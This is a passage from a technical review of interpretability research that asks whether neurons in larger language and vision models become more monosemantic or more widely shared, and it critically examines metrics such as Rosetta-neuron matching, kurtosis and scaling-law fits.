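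*Learning Towards Emergence*, the 2025 sequel, tests the claim about size more directly. It covers six Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and uses text labeled by natural language, programming language, or the part of the training data it came from. For each of 1,000 random neurons per model, the researchers averaged φ over the texts with each label and kept the label with the highest average. These highest averages fell as the models grew. A statistical test of the difference between φ for the best label and φ for all texts showed the same trend.

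The score does identify clear cases. Ten neurons that sparse probing had singled out in each model had much higher φ on their own feature than on other text. It is much less reliable for random neurons, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the labels are nine languages with equally many texts in each, and consider four neurons:

| Neuron | Average φ for its best label |
|---|---|
| Equally active on every French text, zero elsewhere | 8 |
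| Equally active on 10% of French texts, zero elsewhere | 8.9 |
| Active only on texts about fishing, equally often in every language | 1 |
| Random noise | about 1 |

The neuron that misses 90% of French texts scores slightly higher than the perfect French detector, because φ is higher for neurons that fire rarely. More importantly, a neuron that is highly selective for fishing scores no better than noise, because fishing is not among the labels.

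This could produce the reported fall with size. If larger models use more of their neurons for subjects other than the language of a text, a random sample will contain a smaller share of language detectors, and average φ will fall even if every neuron in the sample is as selective as before. The additional statistical test cannot rule this out, because it depends on the same labels. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of labelled texts strongly influences the results and that there is no agreed way to choose them.

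They also trained Pythia models of three sizes with a penalty on the highest values of φ, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Without worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on three sets of questions was on average 2.0% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary training. But on one of the three, ARC-Challenge, every model scored between 17% and 24%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four answers. At 410 million parameters, dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the same improvement. The penalty acts on the residual stream, at the output of each transformer block, so the gains are little evidence about MLP neurons.

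### The case for encouraging monosemantic neurons

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, recommend the opposite of what Wang's group recommends, but they found no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size.

To compare sizes, they multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its row of input weights, W_in, a measure that Gurnee's team had introduced as a sign of superposition. Suppose that six features share two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Each arrow overlaps its neighbours by 0.5. If φ in the MLP formula is ReLU, a neuron that should output 1 for its own feature and 0 for the neighbours needs input weights of length 2 and a bias of −1, because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. With twelve features around the circle, the length has to be about 7.5 and the bias about −6.5. The product goes from −2 to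 about −48, so a strongly negative product suggests that many features share few dimensions.

By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, consistent with Wang's hypothesis. But the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Among GPT-2 models, those with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters were more monosemantic than the one with 355 million. GPT-Neo, a similar 2.7-billion-parameter model from another developer, was less monosemantic than all three. Yan's group warn that such comparisons may be unreliable because the models differ in training data and methods.

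The positive relation they do report is between versions of one model. They trained finished models further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer people prefer. In three GPT-2 models, the weight-and-bias measure then indicated more monosemanticity in the earlier layers and less in the later ones. The Llama models have no biases, so for Llama 2 they instead measured decorrelation (1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's activations on two different inputs), which rose after DPO. When they added a training term that rewards decorrelation, the models matched people's preferences better.

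Both groups define a monosemantic neuron in nearly the same words, but their measures are so different that they cannot all be tracking the same property. One can check this by altering a network in ways whose effect on selectivity is known:

- In a network with ReLU, double a neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output weights. The neuron still responds to the same inputs, and the network's output is exactly the same. Wang's score does not change, because the squared deviation and the variance both quadruple. The weight-and-bias product quadruples as well, which wrongly suggests that the neuron has become less monosemantic if its bias is negative.
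- Rotate all the activations in a layer, as Bau's team did. A rotation preserves the cosine between any two activation vectors, so decorrelation stays the same although the coordinates have become much less selective.

Decorrelation therefore measures how differently a layer as a whole responds to different inputs. It cannot show whether single neurons are selective, and a training method can raise decorrelation without making them selective. The finding also does not contradict Wang's hypothesis, because it compares one model before and after DPO, and the model's size stays the same.

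### Why the studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between Gurnee's study and *Learning Towards Emergence*. Modality and training data cannot explain it, because both studies used Pythia models over the same range of sizes and drew on the same collections of labelled text. They differ in how they chose neurons, and this alone could account for the opposite trends. For example, suppose the smallest model has a dedicated neuron for 50 of the 100 features on a list, and the largest has one for 90. A search for the best neurons would show a clear improvement. But a random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain about four of the dedicated neurons in the small model and usually none in the large one. With a fixed list of features, the share of neurons that match something on the list must fall once the network grows faster than the number of matches, whatever the other neurons do.

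Explanation scores fall in larger language models, while the results in vision stay level. Labels cannot explain this difference, since neither method uses them. Modality may not be the cause either, because the two sets of models barely overlap in size. The image models have at most 89 million parameters, and the smallest Pythia model has 70 million. The two methods also examine different parts of a neuron's behaviour. The human test used only a neuron's most extreme activations, while explanation scores also depend on how well an explanation predicts activations on randomly chosen passages. If neurons in larger models kept one clear main response and gained more weak ones, explanation scores would fall but people would do as well as before. Testing whether modality matters would require using the same measure on both kinds of model at comparable sizes.

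The evidence against a general rise in selectivity is more consistent than the evidence for a general fall. None of the scores for neurons in general improved steadily with size, but the reported declines depend on labels that may suit larger models less well, or on an explainer that may be too weak for them. These declines also come from models that are small and old by current standards. Even the 2025 study used Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. An average over all neurons could also hide the opposite trends that Dravid and colleagues report for Rosetta neurons and the rest.

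## Do larger models have more neurons in common?

Two large models seem to have more neurons in common than two small ones, but the shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of each network. Most of the evidence comes from a June 2026 preprint by Dravid and colleagues, which supports both trends fairly well. The exact rate is less certain, because several of the preprint's curves have only three points and the matching rule may miss more neurons at some model sizes than at others.

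### Copies of the same model

Shared neurons are easiest to look for in copies of one model that differ only in their random starting values. Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of text through five such copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in the first copy of each model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four copies and averaged the four correlations. Some correlation would appear even if single neurons had no counterparts, so they repeated the search with the neurons of each layer randomly mixed together and subtracted the result. They call the difference excess correlation and count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8, compared with 0.25 among the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55 and counts as universal.

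They also ran the test on Pythia-160M:

| Model | Neurons | Universal share | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 4.16% | about 1,530 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | about 460 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 |

(The first two counts are simply the share times the number of neurons. The paper gives the third directly, and it works out at 1.27%, slightly more than the stated share.)

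GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of neurons, yet their shares of universal neurons differ by a factor of more than three, so something other than size has a large effect. The apparent effect of size depends on which of the two we compare with GPT-2 medium, a larger model. GPT-2 medium has a smaller share and a smaller number of universal neurons than GPT-2 small, but about the same share as Pythia-160M and nearly three times as many. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons may become fewer as models grow, but left the question open until someone could test larger models trained from several random starts.

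Redundancy may explain part of the difference. GPT-2 small has more neurons whose weights closely resemble those of another neuron in the same model, and this method counts every duplicate. There can be many duplicates. For example, the team came across 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text.

The choice of copies seems to matter less. For universal neurons, the highest and lowest of the four correlations differ by only about 0.1 on average, so a neuron with a good match in one copy usually has one in all of them. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths. The most common type of universal neuron responds to a specific word or part of a word, and these neurons are mostly in the first two layers.

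### When shared neurons appear, and what they do

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens. With the same threshold of 0.5, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% halfway through and 5.71% at three quarters, so most of the neurons that became universal did so early. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% in the last two layers.

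These percentages are higher than the 4.16% in the earlier study, but they are not directly comparable, because Nandan and colleagues compared the first copy with each of the others separately instead of averaging over all four. The threshold also affects the percentage far more than the stage of training does. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons count as universal with a threshold of 0.4, and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6. A percentage of universal neurons therefore means little without the rule used to count them.

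To find out what universal neurons do, the team set all of them to zero. The model's predictions changed substantially and its loss rose. The effect was by far the largest in the first layer. That makes sense if many neurons there identify particular words, because every later layer builds on their output.

The comparison with other neurons is harder to believe. The paper reports that removing "all non-universal neurons" changed the predictions very little. These are about 95% of the neurons in the MLP layers, and a language model that lost nearly all of its MLP output should fail badly. The team may have removed only a small control group, since the method description mentions "control (non-universal) neurons", but the paper gives no size for such a group. The experiment is good evidence that universal neurons matter to the model, but we can't conclude that they matter more than the rest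 without knowing what they were compared with.

### Matching neurons across model families

Neither study provides much evidence about size, because neither tested models with more than a few hundred million parameters. Dravid and colleagues covered a much wider range by using models that other groups had already trained. Their language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and have between roughly 100 million and 30 billion parameters. None had been further trained to act as a chat assistant. For vision, they matched diffusion models with image-recognition models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters from three families. OpenCLIP was trained to pair images with captions, DINOv2 was trained on images alone to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, and Pixio was trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

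The team first runs the same inputs through both models: about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, or 50,000 generated images spread evenly over 1,000 categories. After lining up the positions in the two models, they compute the Pearson correlation of every neuron u in one model with every neuron v in the other:

sim(u, v) = average over positions t of [(u_t − μ_u) / σ_u] × [(v_t − μ_v) / σ_v]

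Here μ and σ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. Dividing by σ lets a neuron match one that fires ten times as strongly, as long as the two rise and fall together. Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B each have about 524,000 neurons, so comparing two models of this size requires about 275 billion correlations. For 30-billion-parameter models, one comparison takes eight A100 GPUs about a day.

A pair counts as Rosetta neurons if each is the other's best match. Consider two invented models with three neurons each:

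| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

B1 is the best match for all three neurons in model A, and B1's best match is A1, so A1 and B1 are the only Rosetta pair. A2 is the best match for B2, but A2's best match is B1, so A2 and B2 are not a pair.

Each point on a scaling curve is the number of such pairs between two models of about the same size, so the curves do not show whether the neurons that small models share also appear in large ones.

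The team also combined some curves to get stricter counts, such as the number of Pythia neurons with Rosetta partners in both OPT and GPT-2.

### How fast the count grows

Dravid and colleagues fitted a power law for every combination of families in their main analysis, with x as the average number of neurons in the matched models. The exponents fall in the range given earlier, about 0.5 to 0.7, in both language and vision, and also for the stricter counts. The fits have an R² of around 0.99, so they account for about 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the count.

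The language models in the study have between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. The following table shows what a power law implies for 50 times as many neurons:

| Exponent | Growth in Rosetta neurons | Share of the network, relative to the small model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 31% |

With an exponent of 0.6, the larger model has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. The project page of Dravid and colleagues describes Rosetta neurons as growing in number but vanishing as a fraction of all neurons. The fraction vanishes only in the long run, since at this exponent the network has to grow about 316-fold for it to fall to a tenth of its original value.

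The 50-fold figures assume that the exponent for one pair of families would continue to hold outside the sizes tested, because no single curve covers that whole range. The Pythia–OPT curve covers models from about 150 million to about 12 billion parameters, which is roughly a 21-fold range in neurons. The OPT–Qwen2.5 curve covers models from about 1.4 billion to about 31 billion parameters. Each curve has its own constant c, so one can't simply join them.

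The results from copies of GPT-2 neither confirm nor contradict this law. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small or Pythia-160M, so an exponent of 0.6 implies 1.8 times as many shared neurons. It actually had 0.8 times as many shared neurons as GPT-2 small and 2.7 times as many as Pythia-160M. The two studies also define a shared neuron differently, and two sizes are too few to show a trend when models of the same size differ so much.

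### Checks on the method

Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks to check whether the count rises only because larger models have more candidate neurons. They found few matches and no consistent trend with size.

But untrained neurons may behave very differently from trained ones, so the team ran a second test on trained models. They shuffled the positions in one model before computing the correlations, so that they were comparing a neuron's activation on one word with another neuron's activation on an unrelated word. Shuffling keeps each neuron's set of activations the same, including any rare extreme values. The number of matches dropped to between about 20 and 100, again without the power-law trend. Together, the two tests are convincing evidence that the matches come from shared responses to the inputs.

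The team then relaxed the matching rule so that two neurons counted as a pair if each was among the other's k best matches. The number of pairs necessarily rose with k, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. They checked this on one language curve (Pythia–OPT) and one vision curve (OpenCLIP with diffusion models). They also found Rosetta neurons at many depths in the network, with no single depth profile common to all model sizes, so the trend does not come from a single group of layers.

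The checks on the amount of data are less complete. For Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, the set of matches became steadily more stable as the team increased the number of tokens from a thousand to 100 million. They chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and compute. For image models, the set had stabilised by 50,000 images, but the team tested this on the smallest pair.

Neither test shows whether larger models need more data than smaller ones. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in the sample, which is little data for estimating a correlation. If larger models share more of these rare features, a sample of fixed size will miss more of their matches, and the measured exponent will be too low.

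Using generated images seems to be a smaller problem. In the comparison mentioned earlier, the matches from real and generated images had an overlap of about 0.8 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), and the generated images produced about 93% as many matches as the real ones. These figures imply that for every 100 neurons matched on real images, about 86 also match on generated ones, and about seven others match only on generated ones. This is reassuring for small models, but it again leaves open whether the agreement changes with size.

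### The DINOv3 exception

The power law fails for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Extra constraints in DINOv3's training push the intermediate layers to keep certain statistics from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suggest that this changes how the model distributes features over its neurons, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A direct test would be to train the same models with and without the constraints and see whether the law holds without them.

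Three of the four families of image-recognition models that the team examined follow the law. The fourth, DINOv3, does not, even though it is closely related to one that does.

### What three to six points can show

The fits look very good, but each curve has few points. The number of points on each curve comes from the preprint's lists of models. The last column below was calculated separately. It gives the 95% confidence interval for a curve with an exponent of 0.6 and an R² of 0.99, assuming the points scatter independently and normally around the line.

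| Points | Curves | Interval for the exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pythia–GPT-2; OPT–Pythia–GPT-2; DINOv2–diffusion; DINOv2–OpenCLIP–diffusion | −0.17 to 1.37 |
| 4 | Pythia–OPT–Qwen2.5 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 5 | OPT–Qwen2.5; Pixio–diffusion; OpenCLIP–diffusion; Pixio–OpenCLIP–diffusion | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 6 | Pythia–OPT | 0.52 to 0.68 |

The interval for three points is so wide because fitting the two constants leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far the data depart from the line. A three-point curve alone can't rule out an exponent of 1, which would mean a constant share, but the curves with four or more points can.

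A high R² is also easy to reach with three points. If the models are evenly spaced in size on a logarithmic scale, as they nearly are in the Pythia–GPT-2 curve, and the count rises from each model to the next, R² is at least 0.75. If the logarithm of the middle count were equally likely to fall anywhere between those of the other two, R² would be 0.99 or higher about one time in six.

We also can't conclude from an R² of 0.99 that the exponent is constant. A curve with an exponent of 0.7 between the first two points and 0.5 between the last two would have the same R². If the number of neurons increased another 50-fold, the number of Rosetta neurons would increase about 7-fold with an exponent of 0.5 and about 10-fold with the average exponent of 0.6.

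The agreement between curves is better evidence than the fit of any one curve. If the points were as noisy as the widest interval allows, the exponents of the three-point curves would probably be scattered well outside 0.5 to 0.7. But the ten curves are not independent, because four combine matches from the other six, all the vision curves rely on the same few diffusion models, and Pythia and OPT each appear in two of the three pairwise language curves.

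The diffusion model family also changes along the longer vision curves. The first three points use one family, the fourth uses a second, and the fifth uses a third. Part of the rise at the upper end could come from how well the new diffusion model happens to match.

The best support for a falling share therefore comes from four pairwise curves, which are enough to take the finding seriously: Pythia–OPT, OPT–Qwen2.5, diffusion models–Pixio, and diffusion models–OpenCLIP.

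### What the matching rule can miss

Two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar, because the rule sets no minimum correlation. A pair with a correlation of 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.95, and the strongest pair in the table always counts, however low its correlation. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, required an excess of 0.5.

If the number of weak matches grows faster than the number of strong ones, the scaling law for strong matches will have a lower exponent. The combined curves use a stricter rule, which requires matches in more model families, but they don't set a minimum correlation either. Counting only the pairs above a fixed correlation at each model size would show whether the exponent for strong matches is lower.

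The rule can also reject neurons that do have a counterpart. The results of the shuffling test suggest that this may be common, as one can see by calculating how many matches pure chance should produce. Suppose that two models have N and M neurons and that all the correlations in the table are independent random numbers. A pair is a mutual match if its correlation is the highest in both its row and its column, which together contain N + M − 1 entries. Each of these entries is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(N + M − 1). There are NM pairs, so

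expected number of mutual matches = NM / (N + M − 1)

Two models with N neurons each should have about N/2 matches by chance. For networks with 40,000 neurons each, that is around 20,000 matches, but the shuffled models had between 20 and 100.

The real correlations must therefore be far from independent. The likely reason is crowding, in which a few neurons are the best match for many others, as B1 is in the small table above. Each neuron can belong to only one Rosetta pair, so if only 100 neurons in the second model are anyone's best match, there can be at most 100 pairs. Crowding could arise because neurons within a model are correlated, and neurons that behave alike tend to have the same best match in the other model.

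Crowding helps in the shuffling test because it keeps the number of false matches low, but in an ordinary comparison it could hide real matches. In the small table, for example, A2 and B2 have a correlation of 0.5 but are not a Rosetta pair, because A2 correlates more strongly with B1. If B1 did not exist, they would be a Rosetta pair.

This matters for the power law if crowding changes with model size. In a hypothetical case, 10% of neurons have a true counterpart in models of every size, which is 4,000 neurons in a network of 40,000 and 200,000 in a network of 2 million. If the rule finds half of them in the small network but only a tenth in the large one, the counts will be 2,000 and 20,000. The count then grows tenfold while the network grows 50-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.59 even though the true share is constant.

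The test with looser matching is some evidence against an effect this strong. If crowding hid many more pairs in large models, accepting each neuron's k best matches should recover more pairs in those models, and the exponent should rise towards 1. It stayed in a narrow range. But a fixed k is a smaller fraction of the neurons in a larger network, so the test may not correct for crowding equally at every size.

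Untrained networks and shuffled inputs cannot settle this, because they contain no true counterparts that the rule could fail to find. One direct check would be to count, in trained models of each size, how many different neurons are the best match for at least one other neuron. Another would be to match each model with a copy of itself with noise added to the activations. Every neuron would then have a known counterpart, and if the published exponents are right, the rule should find the same fraction of these counterparts in small and large models.

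## Do shared neurons become more selective as the others become less so?

In all six model families that Dravid and colleagues measured, Rosetta neurons are on average more selective in larger models, while the other neurons become less selective or stay at a low level. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. It could explain why earlier studies found no general rise in selectivity. However, Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of larger networks, so their average selectivity could rise even if no neuron becomes more selective.

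### Language models

For each Pythia model, the team took the neurons with a Rosetta partner in an OPT model of similar size. They computed the excess kurtosis of each neuron's cosine similarities with the vocabulary, which is high when the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. The mean rises with model size for Rosetta neurons and falls for the others, although theirs is near zero at every size. OPT and Qwen2.5 show the same broad pattern, with a rising mean for Rosetta neurons and a mean close to zero for the others.

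The matching step uses only activations, and kurtosis is computed only from output weights, so the procedure does not guarantee that Rosetta neurons will have higher kurtosis. But the effect of width on kurtosis could produce much the same pattern.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested whether high kurtosis means that a neuron is monosemantic. They used neurons that other researchers had already linked to specific concepts in two language models with 7 billion parameters. The concept neurons overlapped with random neurons from the same layers, but the median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama 2 and 95% in OLMo. The test is partly circular, because the concept neurons were known for promoting coherent sets of tokens, and kurtosis measures how concentrated a neuron's effect on tokens is.

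Polysemantic neurons can be expected to score lower because mixing unrelated directions reduces kurtosis. If a neuron's output weights are an equal mixture of n unrelated directions, each with excess kurtosis K, the mixture has an excess kurtosis of about K/n, assuming the directions' effects on the vocabulary are independent and equally variable. A neuron that mixes two directions that each score 40 would therefore score about 20, which is still higher than a monosemantic neuron whose single direction scores 10. So kurtosis is a reasonable guide to monosemanticity only among neurons whose component directions have similar kurtosis.

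Avrahamy and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary neurons are mixtures of this kind. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weights and searches for nearby directions with high kurtosis. After finding one, it masks the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times in all. They applied it to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

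Finding high-kurtosis directions is weak evidence, since the method searches for them. The team therefore had a language model describe each direction and write some texts that fit the description and some that did not. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more strongly, compared with 17% to 25% expected by chance. This supports the view that low-kurtosis neurons combine several meanings, but whether neurons combine more meanings as models get larger can't be determined from two models of different families.

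Depth complicates the comparison between Rosetta neurons and the rest. In OLMo 2, Avrahamy's team found that high kurtosis is concentrated in the middle and final layers. Rosetta neurons could therefore have a higher mean kurtosis in one model than in another just because they are in later layers. Their depth does vary between model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, they are more concentrated in the early layers, which should lower their mean kurtosis, so depth probably works against the trend at that size. Comparing the two groups layer by layer would control for depth.

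### Vision models

In vision models, Dravid's team measured selectivity as the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic from their top 20 images. At each size of OpenCLIP, they tested five separate samples of 100 Rosetta neurons and five of 100 other neurons. The share rises with model size for Rosetta neurons and falls for the others. The same happens in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models matched with it.

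With 500 neurons in a group, random sampling alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points when the true share is near 50%, so a moderate trend should be visible. The results for DINOv2 and the diffusion models are not fully independent, because their Rosetta neurons were matched in pairs, with one neuron from each model. The team attributes the similarity of the two shares to this pairing. These curves also cover only three model sizes.

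Because the two trends go in opposite directions, some errors are unlikely to explain them. For instance, if GPT-5.4 recognises features more easily in larger models, or if the generated images are easier to interpret, the share should rise for both groups. An error could still affect the groups differently. For example, GPT-5.4 may wrongly label neurons with very rare subjects as polysemantic, and these may be more common among the non-shared neurons in larger models.

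### Why the average over all neurons can fall

If a share p of neurons are Rosetta neurons, then

average of all neurons = p × (Rosetta average) + (1 − p) × (average of the others)

The following invented example shows how a clear improvement among Rosetta neurons can disappear from the overall average:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons that are Rosetta neurons | 10% | 2% |
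| Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic | 50% | 80% |
| Other neurons judged monosemantic | 20% | 20% |
| All neurons judged monosemantic | 23% | 21% |

The overall share falls because more of the neurons belong to the less selective group, even though neither group becomes less selective. It falls further if the other neurons also become less selective.

The same reasoning applies to kurtosis. If the number of Rosetta neurons grows with an exponent of 0.6, their share of all neurons falls by a factor of about 3.4 over the 21-fold range of the Pythia–OPT curve. Their mean kurtosis would have to rise by more than that factor to increase their contribution to the overall mean.

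This fits several of the earlier results in language models. The declining scores in *Learning Towards Emergence* and in OpenAI's explanation study are averages that mainly reflect neurons without a counterpart in other models, the group that Dravid's team found to be unselective. But a search for the best neuron for each feature can succeed more often in larger models if the few neurons it finds are mostly Rosetta neurons, which is plausible but untested.

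The human experiment in vision is harder to relate to the other results. People's accuracy was about the same for small and large models, although Zimmermann and colleagues had thought larger models might be easier to interpret because they could dedicate more units to single features, without superposition. The experiment sampled 84 random units per model, so it could easily have missed an improvement confined to a small group of units. If 4% of units were shared with other models, the sample would contain three or four of them. Even if people's accuracy on those units rose from 80% to 100%, the average would rise by only 0.8 percentage points.

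But if Dravid and colleagues are right, the average should have fallen, because the large majority of neurons become less selective. It may have stayed flat because the largest model in the human experiment is about as big as the smallest vision models in Dravid's study, and the decline may begin only in larger models. The two studies also measured different units. Zimmermann's team took most of theirs from convolution layers, normalization layers and whole-block outputs, and restricted themselves to MLP layers only in the vision transformers. The flat result is therefore compatible with polarization but isn't evidence for it.

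### The selection argument

Rosetta neurons can be more selective on average in a large model than in a small one even if the two models' neurons are equally selective overall. This will happen if selective neurons are more likely to pass the matching rule and a smaller share of neurons pass it in the large model.

There is good evidence that matching favours selective neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with others in two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. The value a universal neuron computes before the nonlinear function φ is usually negative but occasionally very high, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single, fairly rare feature. For other neurons, this value roughly follows a normal distribution. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons also had a recognisable effect on the vocabulary, such as promoting or suppressing a particular set of tokens.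 These differences are between neurons in the same model, so they exist without any change in model size.

Suppose that selectivity follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in models of every size, and that the matched neurons are exactly the most selective ones. The next table shows how large the effect of selection could be if the matched share falls from 10% to 2%, which is about what an exponent of 0.6 implies for a 50-fold increase in neurons. The values come from the assumed distribution, not from measurements.

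| Matched share | Average of matched neurons | Average of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | −0.20 | 1.95 |
| 2% | 2.42 | −0.05 | 2.47 |

The matched average rises by two thirds of a standard deviation even though no neuron has changed. In real networks, matching would depend less closely on selectivity. If the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and how well it matches were 0.5 (with both normally distributed), all these numbers would be half as large but still change in the same directions.

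The effect could be larger for kurtosis, because a few neurons probably have very high scores. Suppose that doubling the score threshold cuts the number of neurons above it to a quarter. If the matched neurons then go from being the top 10% to the top 2%, their average score rises by a factor of about 2.2.

Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies suited to each modality, to be read as relative trends between populations of neurons, and they do not treat monosemanticity as having a fixed formal definition. Reading the measures as relative trends helps with problems that affect the absolute percentages, such as a lenient prompt, but it does not deal with selection, because the gap between the two groups also widens in the table.

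### What the other neurons show

Under the selection argument, the unmatched neurons should become more selective on average as the matched share shrinks. The neurons that drop out of the matched group are less selective than those that stay but more selective than those they join, so they raise the unmatched average, from −0.20 to −0.05 in the table. Dravid's team instead reports a fall in Pythia, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models. A shrinking matched share cannot produce that fall if the neurons themselves stay the same.

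This is a good reply, though it depends mostly on the vision results. In Pythia, the mean kurtosis of the other neurons falls, but only within a range close to zero, and for OPT and Qwen2.5 the team reports only that it stays close to zero. The small rise expected from selection would be hard to distinguish from no change.

The reply also does not rule out a combination of selection and a general decline in selectivity. Suppose that every neuron in the larger model is 0.3 standard deviations less selective, and that the matched share again falls from 10% to 2%. The average of the matched neurons still rises, from 1.75 to 2.12, while the average of the others falls from −0.20 to −0.35. Together these trends look like polarization, even though every neuron has become less selective. In this example, any uniform decline between about 0.15 and 0.67 standard deviations produces the same pattern.

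Neurons could plausibly become less selective overall as models grow, since explanation scores fall in larger language models. The fall in selectivity among the other neurons is therefore easier to accept as real than the rise among Rosetta neurons, because selection would hide the fall but exaggerate the rise. It is still unclear whether Rosetta neurons themselves become purer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

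A simple test would compare the same share of neurons in every model. If 2% of neurons in the largest model are Rosetta neurons, one could take the 2% with the strongest matches in each model and compare their average selectivity. This requires only the correlations that the matching step already produces. The share comes from the largest model because a larger share would include neurons in that model that have no proper match, which could hide a real rise in selectivity.

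Another test would compare the full distribution of selectivity scores in each model, without matching neurons. If Rosetta neurons are the most selective ones and become more selective with scale, the 99th-percentile score should rise with model size. This comparison would require correcting kurtosis for width first. In vision, a graded score would work better than a yes-or-no label for each neuron, which is too coarse.

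The most direct method would be to follow particular features across model sizes. For example, researchers could identify a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to commas, find its best match in each larger model, and measure how much of each neuron's activity falls on commas. They would need to choose the features in advance, because choosing those with the most selective neurons in the largest model would bias the result towards a rise in selectivity.

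In each of these tests, the measured selectivity should stay the same if there is only selection, fall if selection is combined with a general decline, and rise if there is genuine sharpening.

Following the same features would also show whether the average rises because the Rosetta neurons in larger models respond to different things. A neuron that promotes one programming keyword affects fewer tokens than one that promotes plural nouns, so it will tend to have a higher kurtosis even if both are monosemantic. If more of the Rosetta neurons in larger models promote single keywords, their mean kurtosis will rise even if no neuron becomes more monosemantic.

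## Do neurons take on narrower subjects in larger models?

Larger language models have more neurons that respond to a single word or short phrase, and a larger share of their Rosetta neurons' strongest responses are to code and mathematics. These findings cover only particular groups of neurons, so they don't show that the typical neuron has a narrower subject. Researchers have also looked for neurons devoted to one language or one function at several model sizes, but most fixed in advance how many neurons they would select, so their counts can't show a trend.

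### What kinds of text activate Rosetta neurons

Dravid and colleagues took the Rosetta neurons that each Pythia model shares with an OPT model of similar size. For each neuron, they found the 20 passages that activate it most in the Pile's validation set, which is text held back from training. The Pile labels every document with its source, and the team grouped the 22 sources into five categories. For each category, they computed

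ratio = (category's share of all top passages) / (category's share of all tokens)

Code, for example, makes up 12% of the tokens. If 24% of the top passages are code, the ratio for code is 2. A ratio of 1 means a category's share of the top passages equals its share of the tokens.

As the Pythia models grow, the ratio rises for code and mathematics and falls for general prose and conversation. Qwen2.5 shows the same shift towards code and mathematics. The team also drew three random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons from each model. These neurons had their own preferences, but these stayed about the same at every model size.

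Greater exposure to code can't explain the shift in Pythia, because models of every size were trained on the same data. (Qwen2.5 is weaker evidence on this point because its training data is not public.) But larger models reach a lower loss on the same data, so the shift might still reflect how much a model has learned rather than how many neurons it has. Copies of each Pythia model from many stages of training are public, so one could test this by comparing a fully trained small model with a partly trained large one that has the same loss.

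The "math" category contains only one dataset, DM Mathematics, in which a program generates school-level questions and answers from templates. Research mathematics on ArXiv and programming questions on StackExchange both count as formal text. Because the templates repeat the same phrases, a neuron that responds to wording such as "What is the remainder when" could have all its top passages in DM Mathematics without responding to mathematics anywhere else.

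The highest possible ratio also varies widely by category. If every top passage fell in one category, that category's ratio would be 1 divided by its share of the tokens. The last column below lists these maximums, which are not from the preprint.

| Category | Main sources | Share of tokens | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GitHub | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | DM Mathematics | 3.2% | 31.5 |
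| Formal and scientific | ArXiv, PubMed, court opinions, patents, StackExchange | 46.4% | 2.2 |
| General prose | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| Conversational | Subtitles, chat logs, Hacker News, emails | 4.2% | 24.1 |

Gaining an extra 6.3 percentage points of the top passages would raise the ratio for mathematics from 1 to 3, but the ratio for formal text only from 1 to 1.14. A large rise for mathematics can therefore involve few passages. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size, because the ratio for conversational text falls even though its maximum possible ratio is nearly as high as that of mathematics.

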